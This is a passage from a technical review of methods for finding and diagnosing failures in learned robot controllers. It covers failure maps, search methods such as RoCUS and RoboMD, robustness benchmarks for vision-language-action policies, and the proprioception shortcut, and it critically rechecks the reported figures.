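ISS measures the change in a single prediction so that later errors do not obscure the immediate effect of each mask. However, a harmless change can also receive a large score. The researchers acknowledge that this can happen when a policy has several good ways to proceed. For example, if a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, a small blur might switch it from left to right. The squared change would be large even though both routes would work.

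The outcome also depends on how the cue changes, as in the earlier marker example. If someone moves the lamp so that the shadow falls closer to the gripper, a policy that judges height by the shadow may lower the gripper too slowly but still reach the table. If someone switches the lamp off, the policy may close the gripper in mid-air, as though it were already at the table.

The paper's main reply to this objection is the correlation between NMR and success, but that correlation is across different tasks under ordinary conditions. A direct test would be to change the walls and lighting in tasks with high and low ratios and run both groups in closed loop. If NMR measures a harmful dependence, the tasks with high ratios should lose a larger share of their original success.

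## Searching the workspace for regions of failure

Altering part of a scene tests an existing suspicion. To find failures that nobody suspects, a tester can make a failure map by varying the robot's conditions over their whole range, running the controller many times and plotting where it fails.

The tester first chooses the quantities to vary, such as the object's position and height, the camera's angle or the arm's starting pose, and a range for each that matches where the robot will work. The tester then picks settings, on a regular grid or at random, and runs the controller from each one. A map of the results can show success, the final distance from the target, or the smallest clearance from an obstacle. Distances give more information per trial because they distinguish a narrow success from an easy one.

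### What a map costs

An inverse-kinematics network always returns the same output for a given pose, so mapping the whole workspace needs only one query per pose and takes little computation. The obstacle scenes used for the three IKNet-style networks were far too few to make such a map. Most other controllers need repeated trials because small variations can change the outcome.

Suppose a tester wants to tell cells of the tabletop where the robot succeeds 90% of the time from cells where it succeeds 60% of the time. One reasonable rule is to run 20 trials per cell and flag the cell if 15 or fewer succeed. This flags 4% of the good cells and misses 5% of the bad ones. Running only 5 trials and flagging cells with 3 or fewer successes would flag 8% of the good cells and miss 34% of the bad ones. Even with 20 trials, a map of 100 good cells would contain about four false alarms, so each flagged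 cell is worth testing again.

If there are $d$ quantities with $k$ settings each and $n$ trials per cell, the total number of trials is

$$N = n\,k^{d}.$$

Testing an object at ten positions along the table and ten across it, with 20 trials at each of the 100 combinations, takes 2,000 trials, or about 33 hours at one minute each. Adding ten settings each for the object's height, its rotation, the camera's angle and the brightness of the light raises the total to 20 million trials, or 38 years. A thousand simulations running in parallel at normal speed would still take two weeks. Varying the starting pose of a seven-joint arm would add seven more quantities.

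Random sampling needs far fewer trials if the failure depends on only a few quantities. A tester can vary all six at once and plot the results by the object's position alone. With 2,000 trials, a cell that covers 1% of the table still gets about 20. But a failure that occurs only when every quantity is within a particular tenth of its range would turn up about once in a million trials. Plotting two quantities at a time can also hide a failure that depends on a third. If the robot always fails at a tenth of the camera angles and succeeds 90% of the time at the rest, the cell's average success rate is still 81%.

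### Attainment regions

Another way to save trials is to assume that similar conditions give similar results. *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2021) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untested points from nearby tested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

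Their robot, again a Husky, had to drive up a ramp. They varied the ramp's angle from 0 to 30°, whether synthetic ice was present, and the three gains of the wheel controller, which set how strongly it reacts to errors in speed. They ran just over 400 simulated trials and fitted the model in about a minute. The attainment region is the set of conditions and gains for which the model predicts a success rate of at least 80%.

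The region was smaller when the ramp was icy, and a high proportional gain (how strongly the controller reacts to the current error) could then worsen the result. The other two gains made no difference. For an icy ramp of about 22°, the model's suggested change was to lower it to 8°.

They also tested one of the model's suggestions on the real vehicle. With one set of gains, the robot failed on an icy ramp of about 14°, and the model predicted a success rate of 52%. The model suggested new gains with a predicted rate of 80%, and the robot succeeded in all three trials with them. This is encouraging, but a robot with a true success rate of 52% would still succeed three times in a row 14% of the time.

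The Husky's controller is a short formula rather than a learned policy, so only part of the method applies to the controllers discussed here. A tester can still map a neural network's success over the conditions, but the network has no short list of gains to adjust. The smoothness assumption is also risky, because the model will predict success inside a thin band of failures if the tests on either side all succeed. This could happen with a network that switches between two elbow solutions.

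Smith and Ramamoorthy chose the ramp's angle and the ice as features by hand. They warn that automatically chosen features, such as the sharpness of the camera image, might correlate with success without causing it. A failure map can therefore have its own spurious features.

### Sampling situations that produce a chosen behaviour

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, search for situations that are both likely to occur and likely to produce a behaviour that the tester specifies, such as passing close to an obstacle. If $t$ is a situation, $\tau$ is the robot's path and $b^*$ is the target value of the behaviour, the method samples from

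$$p(t,\tau \mid \hat b = b^*) \;\propto\; p(\hat b = b^* \mid t,\tau)\; p(\tau \mid t)\; \pi(t).$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the probability of situation $t$ in normal use, and $p(\tau \mid t)$ is the probability that the controller takes path $\tau$ in that situation. The first factor follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$, so it is large when the measured behaviour is close to the target.

The search changes the current situation slightly, runs the controller in the new one and compares the two results. Suppose the target clearance is zero and $\sigma$ is 5 cm. If the robot passes 10 cm from an obstacle in the current situation and 5 cm from it in an equally likely new one, the new situation is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as probable, so the search always moves to it. It would accept the reverse move only 22% of the time. The search therefore spends most of its time in situations near the target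 clearance without settling on the single most extreme one.

Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each search and discarded the first half. Each search took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card. In their first domain, a point-sized robot crosses a flat arena with obstacles defined by 15 points. Those points have 30 coordinates, so a grid with only two settings for each coordinate would have over a billion cells.

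They compared three kinds of controller in this arena: a planner that grows a random tree of possible paths, a formula that bends a straight path around obstacles (a dynamical system), and a neural network that imitates the planner's smoothed paths. They searched for runs that stayed close to the straight line to the goal. The runs they found for the planner and the formula were mostly symmetrical, but the network's runs usually went round the left side. Restarting the search gave the same result, so the preference came from the network. They attribute it to chance imbalances in the network's data or training.

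The network's paths also passed very close to obstacles. This time the cause was clearer. The smoothing step had pulled the demonstrated paths tight around the obstacles. Such paths could lead to collisions on a real robot with imprecise motors. Neither finding came from looking for failures, and a success rate would not have revealed either.

In the second domain, a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm started above a table with a T-shaped divider and reached for targets under the divider, on its left or right side. A reinforcement-learning policy replaced the imitation network. The dynamical system succeeded in under 15% of runs with the arm, but in every run when it controlled a hand without an arm. Because it failed so often, Zhou and colleagues searched for its best runs instead and found that all the successes were on the left.

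The formula kept the hand away from the divider but did not account for the forearm and elbow, which could get stuck, mostly on the right. Increasing the margin around the divider from 10 to 20 cm made the successful targets symmetrical. The paper describes the improvement as drastic but does not give the new success rate. The fault was in a controller designed by people, not a learned one, but the same search would work on a learned policy.

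### A search that learns where failures are

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, train a second network to search for a policy's failures. They start with a limited set of real or simulated runs under different conditions, such as new table colours, lighting and objects, and label each one a success or a failure. An encoder then turns each run's image and a short description into a list of 512 numbers. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the lists for two runs, part of its training minimises

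$$\sum_{\text{same outcome}} d_{ij} \;+ \sum_{\text{different outcome}} \max(0,\, m - d_{ij}),$$

which pulls runs with the same outcome together and pushes runs with different outcomes at least $m$ apart. A reinforcement-learning agent then moves through this space and receives a reward for reaching failures.

The agent takes the outcome at each point from the nearest labelled run instead of running the robot. The search therefore takes very little compute, but the failures it finds are predictions. If no labelled run resembles a certain failure, the nearest one may well be a success, and the agent would then wrongly predict success at that point.

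To test the agent's predictions, Sagar and colleagues checked whether it ranked a known failure as riskier than a known success. It was right for 80.7% of pairs on average over three simulated tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The best general-purpose vision-language model they tried scored 54.3%. On 21 unseen conditions, the agent scored between 61 and 80%, depending on the task and policy. This accuracy is good enough for deciding which conditions to test first, but not for declaring a condition safe.

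They also used the predicted failures to choose extra training data for a policy that lifts a cube. Its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all the known failures used about seven times as much data and reached 85.5%. This result is surprising, and the comparison covers only one simple simulated task.

### Where current policies fail

Recent tests of VLAs cover many conditions but usually sort them into broad groups instead of mapping each one. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 simulated table scenes with 1 to 12 irrelevant objects. They measured clutter from the variety of colours, contrasts and edge directions in the robot's own view and a view from above. They excluded scenes in which the target was more than half hidden or impossible to grasp.

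Adding the clutter lowered the success rates of the three policies tested on all the tasks from 74% to 48% (CogACT), 71% to 47% (π0) and 59% to 24% (SpatialVLA). CogACT and π0 had nearly the same average but different weaknesses. CogACT was better than π0 at reaching the right object but worse at grasping it. When π0 failed to reach the target, its hand sometimes never came within half a metre of it, which suggests it was reaching for something else.

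Rasouli and colleagues say that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0, but their other figures put the share at 58% or more. CogACT succeeded in 48% of scenes, π0 in 47%, and at least one of the three policies in about 67%, so CogACT and π0 must both have succeeded in at least $48 + 47 - 67 = 28\%$ of scenes. The 45% is probably a share of all the scenes in which any policy succeeded. The policies still differed in many scenes, but less than the 45% figure suggests.

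They also conclude that partly hiding the target greatly reduces success. Their rates for hidden and visible targets add up to the overall rate (12.4% + 34.6% = 47.0% for π0), so these seem to be shares of all scenes. The hidden-target rate could therefore be low simply because fewer scenes had a hidden target. Their separate plot of success against the hidden fraction is better evidence. Success drops steeply at first, then levels off at around 20%.

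In 216 scenes on a real UR5e arm, π0's success rate also tended to fall as clutter increased. Training on cluttered examples raised the success rate from 47% to 65%, but grasp failures fell only from 29% to 23%.

The seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus* give a broader picture. As *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes the official procedure, models train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and then face the changed scenes without further training. Two of the changes have been especially difficult:

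| Model | Success with camera moved | Success with new starting pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% |

The first two rows come from *LIBERO-Plus*, the third from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the fourth from *ΔWAM* (2026). For comparison, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of runs with a new background, and ABot-M0 in 94.9% with new lighting.

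Some models now handle new starting poses well, but even some of the best still struggle when the camera is moved. ΔWAM had the highest overall score in its own comparison, 87.8%, but was 14.9 points behind the best competitor on camera changes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy that beat its closest baseline by 18.3 points overall succeeded in only 9.8% of runs with the camera moved.

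Each group's score is still an average. OpenVLA-OFT's 56.4% for camera changes combines 88.3% on one set of tasks with 38.7% on another. *RoboSeed* ran each of the 10,030 altered scenes only once. That is enough to estimate the rate for 1,550 new starting poses to within about 2.5 points, but not to show which of those poses fail reliably. The paper also cautions that some kinds of change are harder than others. A lower score for camera changes than for lighting therefore does not prove that a policy relies more on the viewpoint, since the testers may have moved the camera a long way.

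A policy may also have a second camera that the test does not change. It could then do well by ignoring the moved camera, and the test would not show whether it had learned to handle a new viewpoint. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blacks out the camera on the robot's wrist.

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) test position more directly. In ten simulated tasks, they always placed the target objects on one half of the table during training and on the other half during testing, with 50 runs per task. GR00T-N1.6 and π0 did much worse than on the same tasks with objects in familiar positions, while π0.5's performance dropped comparatively little. Because the test has only two zones, it shows whether a skill transfers to the other half of the table but not where in that half it fails.

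The scenes also contain other objects and destinations, so a policy can carry out the wrong task. The language-following rate is $L = S/(S+D)$, where $S$ is the rate of correct completions and $D$ is the rate of wrong ones. On the new half of the table, GR00T-N1.6 had $S = 23.2\%$ and $L = 53.7\%$, which implies that it did the wrong task in about 20% of runs and completed nothing in the remaining 57%. With kinds of objects it had not seen in training, π0.5 did the wrong task more often than the right one, in about 33% of runs versus 26%. The two policies seem to need different fixes, though Wilcox and colleagues point out that a run with nothing completed could have either cause.

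In the two-armed version, moving the scene changes which arm has to act. Policies performed fairly well when a simple task switched to the other arm, but much worse when that arm had to handle something with moving parts, such as a cabinet.

Wilcox and colleagues also mapped where the target objects appeared in their single-arm training data. No part of the table was more than about 15% above or below even coverage. A map like this would be useful beside any failure map, because if the robot fails in a region with plenty of demonstrations, the cause is probably something other than missing data.

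### Joint limits and singularities

Some regions of failure come from the arm rather than the controller. Whether joint limits are the cause is fairly easy to check. For each pose the task requires, an exact inverse-kinematics solver can search for joint angles within the limits. If none exist, no controller could succeed there.

Singularities are less obvious because the arm can reach the pose but has trouble moving through it. The hand's velocity $\dot x$ depends on the joint velocities $\dot q$ through a matrix called the Jacobian:

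$$\dot x = J(q)\,\dot q .$$

At a singularity, $J$ loses rank, so there is a direction in which no joint movement can move the hand. Close to one, movement in that direction needs very fast joints. Take two links of 130 and 124 mm, as in the OpenManipulator-X, with the elbow bent by an angle $\theta$. If $r$ is the distance from shoulder to wrist, then

$$\left|\frac{dr}{d\theta}\right| = \frac{l_1 l_2 \sin\theta}{r}.$$

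Moving the wrist outwards at 10 cm per second requires an elbow speed of about 1.1 radians per second when the elbow is bent by 90°, but 18 radians per second when it is bent by only 5°, which could easily be too fast for the motor. A tester can calculate the required joint speeds along each failed path and compare them with the motors' limits.

The earlier check of whether any other controller can do the task also works here, for example with a motion planner that knows exactly where everything is. In the divider task, both the planner and the reinforcement-learning policy could reach targets on the right, so the arm's reach did not cause the dynamical system's failures there. In the clutter study, at most a third of the scenes can have been physically impossible, because at least one policy succeeded in each of the others.

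If the second controller fails too, there may be a physical limit, or both controllers may be poor. Retraining the policy from different random starting weights can help distinguish these cases. A failure caused by chance in training should move or disappear, while one caused by a physical limit will stay in the same place. This would be a good test of the imitation network's preference for the left.

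The arm's geometry can also make a function hard to learn. For example, the correct base angle changes rapidly close to the base axis, and a network may smooth out that change. An exact solver computes the angle correctly there, so the error is a learned failure even though it occurs next to a singularity.

### From a region to a cause

A failure map shows where in the workspace the robot fails, and attribution can then suggest why. This requires comparing attributions for examples from both sides of the failure region's border. The examples should otherwise be as similar as possible and come from before the robot starts to fail.

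The earlier marker example shows why the failures alone are not enough. The shortcut controller gives the object's position a weight of 0.2 and the marker's a weight of 0.8. Suppose that in one corner of the table the marker is out of view and its reading drops to 0. With the object at 1, the marginal Shapley values are:

| | Object | Marker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the corner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
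| Inside the corner | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The marker's score falls from 0.8 to 0 at the border, which is the useful clue. Someone who looked only at the failures would miss this drop and conclude that the marker had no influence.

A change in a score is only a clue, because scores also change whenever the inputs do. If the object were at 2 instead of 1 inside the corner, its score would double even though nothing was wrong. Comparing two regions where the controller works shows how much the scores normally vary. The tester then has to change the marker's reading directly. If the missing reading causes the failure, restoring it inside the corner should make the robot succeed, and removing it elsewhere should make the robot fail. If only one of these happens, something else about the corner probably matters too.

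RoCUS, attainment regions and RoboMD do not include this comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest applying explanation methods to the runs their search finds, for example to learn which sensor caused a swerve. They leave this to future work because other researchers had found problems with existing methods.

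## Changing inputs and architecture in response to a finding

Once a tester has traced a failure to one input, the simplest repair may be to remove that input. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed proprioception for this reason. They diagnosed the failure by changing the input and watching the robot, without heatmaps or attribution scores.

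### Removing the hand's position

A π0 policy was fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen into a holder, always on a table 80 cm high. The policy received camera images and the hand's absolute position, and it output movements relative to the hand's current pose. It succeeded in all 30 trials at the training height and failed all 60 trials on tables 72 and 90 cm high.

They then shifted the height reading by the change in table height, so that the policy received the same numbers as at 80 cm. They also trained one policy with random errors of up to 5 cm in the reading and another with no proprioception.

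| Position input | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | One, ordinary | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Height shifted to match the table | One, ordinary | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Random errors in height | One, ordinary | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Removed | One, ordinary | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Removed | Two, wide-angle | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The shift is the most informative test. Correcting the height reading alone turned 60 failures into 60 successes, so the policy relied on that reading and this reliance caused the failures. Because tables vary in height, the same reliance will predictably cause failures in use.

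A simple model suggests why a policy would learn to rely on the height reading. On a table of fixed height, the policy can estimate the hand's height above the table from either the images or the reading. Suppose the typical error is 1 cm from the images and 0.1 cm from the reading. The most accurate weighted average weights each source by one over its squared error, so the reading gets $100/(100+1)$, or 99%, of the weight. If someone then raises the table by 10 cm, the policy's estimate is 9.9 cm too high, and the robot lowers its hand too far. Adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the reading during training, with a mean square of $5^2/3 \approx 8.3$, cuts its weight to about 11% and the mistake to about 1.1 cm. This is consistent with the noise helping only partly, although a real network may not average its inputs in this way.

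Removing proprioception works only if the policy outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current pose. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues used absolute hand poses or joint angles instead, the policy still succeeded at the training height but failed every trial with a new table height or holder position. Relative joint movements also failed, because the same joint movement moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture. With the OpenManipulator-X's links, for example, turning the elbow by 0.1 radians changes the distance from shoulder to wrist by about 9 mm when the elbow is bent by 90°, but by only about 3 mm when it is bent by 30°.

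The cameras also have to show everything the task requires. With only an overhead camera, the policy without proprioception succeeded in 22% of trials at new heights. Adding one ordinary wrist camera raised this to 87%, and using two wide-angle cameras, above and below the hand, raised it to 98%. (The 87% conflicts with the table above, which gives 47 successes out of 60, or 78%, for what appears to be the same set-up.) When the pen holder was moved sideways by 5 or 10 cm, the success rates for these three camera set-ups were 13%, 27% and 58%, respectively.

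Zhao, Lu and colleagues then removed the overhead camera, and both rates rose to 100%. On a table 100 cm high, the policy failed every trial with the overhead camera and succeeded in every trial without it. They attribute the failures to the unfamiliar overhead images. A fixed camera also shows where things are in the room, so the policy may have kept part of its original shortcut by getting that information from the images.

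The results held for other tasks and two other kinds of policy. Removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% with sideways changes. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in only 18% of trials after the researchers moved the robot's arms by 15 cm. Without proprioception, it succeeded in 83%. Success under the training conditions barely changed in any task.

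This is strong evidence for all four claims about a feature, but the repair may have side effects. Zhao, Lu and colleagues warn that a vision-only policy may need more training when the background changes, and that an idle second arm may occasionally move unexpectedly, but they don't measure how often either happens. They also give a single success rate for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they retrained the policies.

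### The case for keeping proprioception

A year later, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, argued for keeping proprioception, based on a larger comparison. They trained π0.5 with and without it and tested each version on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, 50 times per task. Without proprioception, the model succeeded in 54.6% of runs. They tried five ways of supplying the readings, such as writing them into the text prompt or sending them directly to the part of the network that generates actions. All five raised the success rate, by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

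Only the largest gain, from the text prompt, had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 points), and this interval does not account for variation between training runs. Gains on some groups of tasks were larger. The text prompt added 7.0 points on tasks that involved moving objects. Placing the readings next to the image and language inputs added 6.1 points on tasks with doors, drawers and similar objects, but reduced performance on knobs and switches by 1.2 points.

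These results don't contradict the earlier study, because they measure average success across simulated kitchens rather than success at table heights outside the training range. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also found little difference on LIBERO, where π0 succeeded in 93.8% of runs with proprioception and 94.5% without it. An ordinary benchmark would therefore have revealed neither the fault nor the benefit of fixing it. The readings in the kitchen tasks also included the position of the robot's mobile base, so some of the gains may come from knowing where the robot is in the room.

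Another option is to keep the input but measure it from a different starting point. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes research suggesting that absolute readings are fragile when the robot's reference frame changes, and that readings relative to the start of each run can be more robust. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) compares absolute and relative readings, and includes a policy with neither proprioception nor extra cameras. Many existing robots would have to remove proprioception without adding cameras.

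Relative readings would not solve the table problem by themselves. If the hand starts at height $z_0$, the policy receives $z_t - z_0$. Moving the origin of the coordinate system by 10 cm changes both heights equally, so their difference stays the same. But if someone raises only the table by 10 cm, the hand starts at its usual height and meets the pen 10 cm higher than in training, so the relative reading at the pen is also 10 cm higher. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors* also raises the possibility that a policy uses the robot's starting pose as a shortcut for choosing what to do.

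Whether to keep an absolute reading therefore depends on the job. A robot bolted beside a fixed shelf can safely use the reading to find the shelf, but a robot that moves between kitchens can't.

### Redesigns that start from attribution scores

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), Yu, Yang and colleagues used attribution to choose the inputs for a simulated four-legged robot. They scored each input's importance to trained policies, then trained new policies with only the most important inputs, which included joint positions, the direction of gravity and the body's velocity. The new policies performed about as well as policies with more inputs.

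In this case an explanation did prompt the change, but the aim was to use fewer sensors rather than to remove a spurious feature. Dropping the lowest-scoring inputs could make a shortcut worse. In the earlier two-input example, an engineer who did this to the shortcut controller would remove the object and keep the marker. The same procedure would probably also have kept the height reading in the pen task.

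Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *From explanation to synthesis*, used a heatmap to help replace a network with a short program. Their PR2 robot had to visit four coloured blocks and a rubber duck in order, then reverse direction each time it reached the duck. They assumed the movement consisted of simple controllers, each driving the joints towards one goal position at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The hard part was finding the goals from a single demonstration.

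Their method has several stages:

1. Train a network to predict the robot's movements from images and joint angles, using 1,700 examples.
2. Take joint positions from later in the demonstration as possible goals, and calculate where the hand would appear in the image at each one.
3. Favour the goals at which the network's output has a large gradient with respect to the image.
4. Keep the goals and speeds that best reproduce the demonstrated movement.
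5. Group similar controllers and search their sequence for loops and reversals, which become the program.
6. Train further networks to find each goal in a new image.

The result was five controllers and a program that a person could read and edit. When Burke and colleagues rearranged the blocks, the new system could still visit them in the original order, while the original network failed. This comparison provides little evidence about the heatmap, because the original network had no memory and could not have performed the full task anyway.

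In a more useful comparison, they repeated the search without the heatmap, and it failed to find sensible goals. The average effective number of candidates, which measures how many of the 50 still fitted the movement, was 28.1 without the heatmap and 32.1 with it. That difference is small, but the number varied more with the heatmap, which made it easier to detect when the robot switched goals.

The heatmap could help even if it was quite unreliable, because a highlighted patch became a goal only if the arm moved towards it. Using a heatmap this way is better than treating it as a finding. Burke and colleagues point out that the approach would probably not suit obstacle avoidance, where the important parts of the image are places the arm avoids.

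### Heatmaps drawn after the results were known

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, studied pooling, the step that condenses a network's feature maps before the policy uses them. Average pooling outputs the mean activity of each map, which shows whether a visual pattern is present but not where. Spatial softmax, which also produced the feature points in Kim and Choi's policies, outputs the pattern's average position:

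$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{F_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{m,n} e^{F_{mn}/\tau}}, \qquad x_c = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,x_{ij} .$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the map's activity at horizontal coordinate $x_{ij}$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest activity dominates. The vertical coordinate is computed the same way. If a cup moves from the left edge of the image to the right, the map's average activity may stay the same while $x_c$ goes from about −1 to about +1.

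Policies with spatial softmax succeeded in 90.0% of runs on three simulated tasks, averaged over three types of policy, compared with 81.1% for average pooling, 71.9% for maximum pooling and 70.7% for no pooling. Spatial softmax also produced the cleanest heatmaps, concentrated on the objects. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that clean heatmaps are associated with better control.

Their next experiment weakens that suggestion. On ToolHang, a precise task in which the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, spatial softmax had the lowest success rate, at 4.7%, and no pooling had the highest, at 8.7%. They suspected that the network had shrunk the image too far before pooling. It reduces an 84 × 84 pixel image to a 3 × 3 grid, so each cell spans 28 pixels. Removing the last shrinking stage raised spatial softmax's success rate to 7.3%, and taking positions from several stages raised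 it to 11.3%.

This led to their new design, PRISM, which applies spatial softmax at several stages of the network, then uses the coarsest result to decide which finer details to pass on. Average success on ToolHang rose from 5.0% to 13.4% for two types of policy. On a set of ten longer LIBERO tasks, it rose from 22.0% to 53.5%. On a real arm, PRISM and the older design both scored 70% on one of the two tasks tested and 80% on the other.

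The success rates prompted the redesign and the heatmaps only illustrated it, much as Chen, Tsai and colleagues used SHAP to compare their three IKNet-style networks. Part of the heatmaps' neatness may even come from the pooling formula. If the heatmaps use gradients, the relevant gradient for spatial softmax is

$$\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial F_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij}\,(x_{ij}-x_c)}{\tau},$$

which is close to zero wherever the map has little activity. For average pooling, the gradient is the same everywhere. A cleaner picture could therefore reflect how the network condenses its maps and not a better choice of what to look at. Repeating the heatmaps with random weights would help to separate the two.

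### Explanations built into the controller

SIR, the graph-based design by Mattes and colleagues, has an explanation as one of its working parts. It turns each object in the camera image into a node, described by a picture cropped to the object's bounding box and by the box's coordinates. Another part of the network scores every node, taking the instruction into account, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. SIR deletes the others before the remaining nodes exchange information, then averages what is left:

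$$g = \frac{\sum_n w_n X_n}{\text{number of nodes kept}},$$

where $X_n$ describes node $n$ and $w_n$ is its score, or zero for a deleted node. The action generator receives $g$ and the instruction, but not the original image. A list of the kept nodes is therefore much closer to the policy's real inputs than a heatmap is.

SIR succeeded in 19.5% of runs over 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 14.8% for the image-based policy and 17.0% for a version that kept every node. It did much better with levers (48.5% against 23.7%) but slightly worse with drawers, and it almost never succeeded at picking and placing an object. Adding unfamiliar objects lowered the image-based policy's average by 3.3 points and hardly affected SIR. The version that kept every node was about as robust, so this robustness seems to come from dividing the scene into objects, not from the selection that provides the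 explanation.

In a task where the robot must close a cabinet or microwave door, SIR kept almost no nodes except those for the robot's body and gripper. It still beat a variant that usually kept the door. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the door's position varied so little in the data that the policy could repeat a fixed movement. This is a good lead on a hidden failure mode, and resembles the shortcut that Zhao, Lu and colleagues found.

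This argument has two possible gaps. A rectangular crop around the robot may include part of the door. The network that scores the nodes also takes all of them as input, and a kept node's score multiplies its contribution, so information about a deleted object could reach the policy through the scores. Moving the door would show whether it still affects the policy. Mattes and colleagues did not report this test or try to repair the bias.

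In *CIVIL* (2025), by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, a person tells the robot what matters, which reverses the usual direction of explanation. The person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and mentions those objects aloud during the demonstrations. Software then blacks out everything else in the images and digitally removes the markers.

Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder $f$ learns to extract features from the blacked-out images $y'$, including the positions of the markers, and a policy learns to act on them. In the second, another network $c$ learns to produce the same features from the full images $y$ by minimising

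$$\sum \big\| f(x, y') - c(x, y) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the robot's joint state. The finished robot uses only $c$, so it needs no markers or spoken hints.

In one simulated test, the robot learned to pick up a block from the left and right sides of a table, then had to pick it up from the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL also trained on extra images of the block in random places, labelled with its position. These images contained no robot actions, but they gave CIVIL more exposure to the middle of the table than most of the other methods had.

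In CIVIL's tests on a real robot arm, the training scenes contained planted shortcuts, such as a tomato can that was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables. CIVIL did better than both competing methods in all four tasks. It prevents shortcuts that the teacher can foresee, but it doesn't diagnose a controller that is already trained. If the teacher forgets to mention an obstacle, the robot may learn to ignore it.

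### Data, noise and corrections at run time

Engineers often have easier options than a new architecture. Zhao, Lu and colleagues compared several on the pen task, all with two wide-angle wrist cameras. At the new heights, the robot succeeded 98% of the time without proprioception, 63% with random errors added to the height reading, and only 12% with demonstrations recorded at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm. The varied-height set had 300 demonstrations, the same as the original set, so the comparison is fair for a fixed amount of recording time.

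They conclude that the position input inherently limits how well a policy copes with new positions. That conclusion is too strong, because the tests at 72 and 90 cm were outside the range of the varied demonstrations. An engineer who expected those heights would have recorded some demonstrations there. The random errors also reached only 5 cm, while the tables differed from the training height by 8 and 10 cm. Larger errors might have worked better. With large enough errors, the position reading becomes useless, and the result should approach that of removing the input.

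Training on more varied data keeps an input that may be useful elsewhere. It can also fix shortcuts that don't come from any single input, as adding a third object did for the viewpoint shortcut in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. But the effort of collecting the data rises quickly with the number of things that have to vary.

Editing observations at run time can be the quickest repair. With an ordinary wrist camera and the table at 90 cm, shifting the height reading worked in all 30 trials, while removing proprioception worked in 17. The correction for a table of height $h$ is $z' = z - (h - 80)$, in centimetres. Someone has to measure $h$, and a 3 cm measurement error shifts the policy's height input by 3 cm. BYOVLA's image edits can also be wrong. Run-time edits suit a known fault in a robot already in use, but a redesign makes more sense when the fault would otherwise return at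 every new site.

### A trial of whether explanations help

None of these studies shows that engineers with an explanation repair a controller better than engineers without one. The user study in *CIVIL* came closest to making this comparison. Ten people each taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes using demonstrations alone and five minutes using markers and speech as well. Attaching the markers counted towards the limit, so they gave about nine demonstrations with the extra information and eleven without it. The robot succeeded over 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% with ordinary imitation.

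The researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations before training, so the study compares two data sets on one task, not ten separate teachers. It also tests explanations given to a robot rather than to engineers. A trial with engineers could work as follows.

Organisers collect controllers with different faults, some planted and some that arose on their own. They assign each controller to several engineering teams, and every team gets the same training data, computing time, robot time and working hours. Some teams also receive attribution scores or heatmaps, and the time they spend on these counts towards their hours. Other teams receive heatmaps from an untrained copy of the network. If these help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from looking closely at the images and not from the explanation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the same logic to test whether a history of past readings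 helps. They compared a policy that received the history with one that received the current reading repeated the same number of times.

The organisers would have to decide whether to give the teams a failure map. If they do, the trial measures whether explanations help to repair a known fault. To measure whether explanations help to find a hidden failure mode, the organisers would have to withhold the map and include some fault-free controllers to count false alarms.

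Each team submits a redesign, and the organisers train it from several random starting points because results can vary widely between runs. With one type of policy, PRISM's success rate on ToolHang was 12.7%, with a spread of 8.1 points over three training runs. Its advantage over the older design was 7.4 points, so a single run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

The final tests should use regions that no team has seen. If the teams worked with tables 72 and 90 cm high, the organisers could test at 68, 77 and 95 cm, along with new lighting and camera positions. Otherwise a team could do well by adding demonstrations at exactly the heights on its map.

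The number of teams matters more than the number of robot trials. If $\sigma$ is the typical variation between teams and $\delta$ is the benefit to be detected, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

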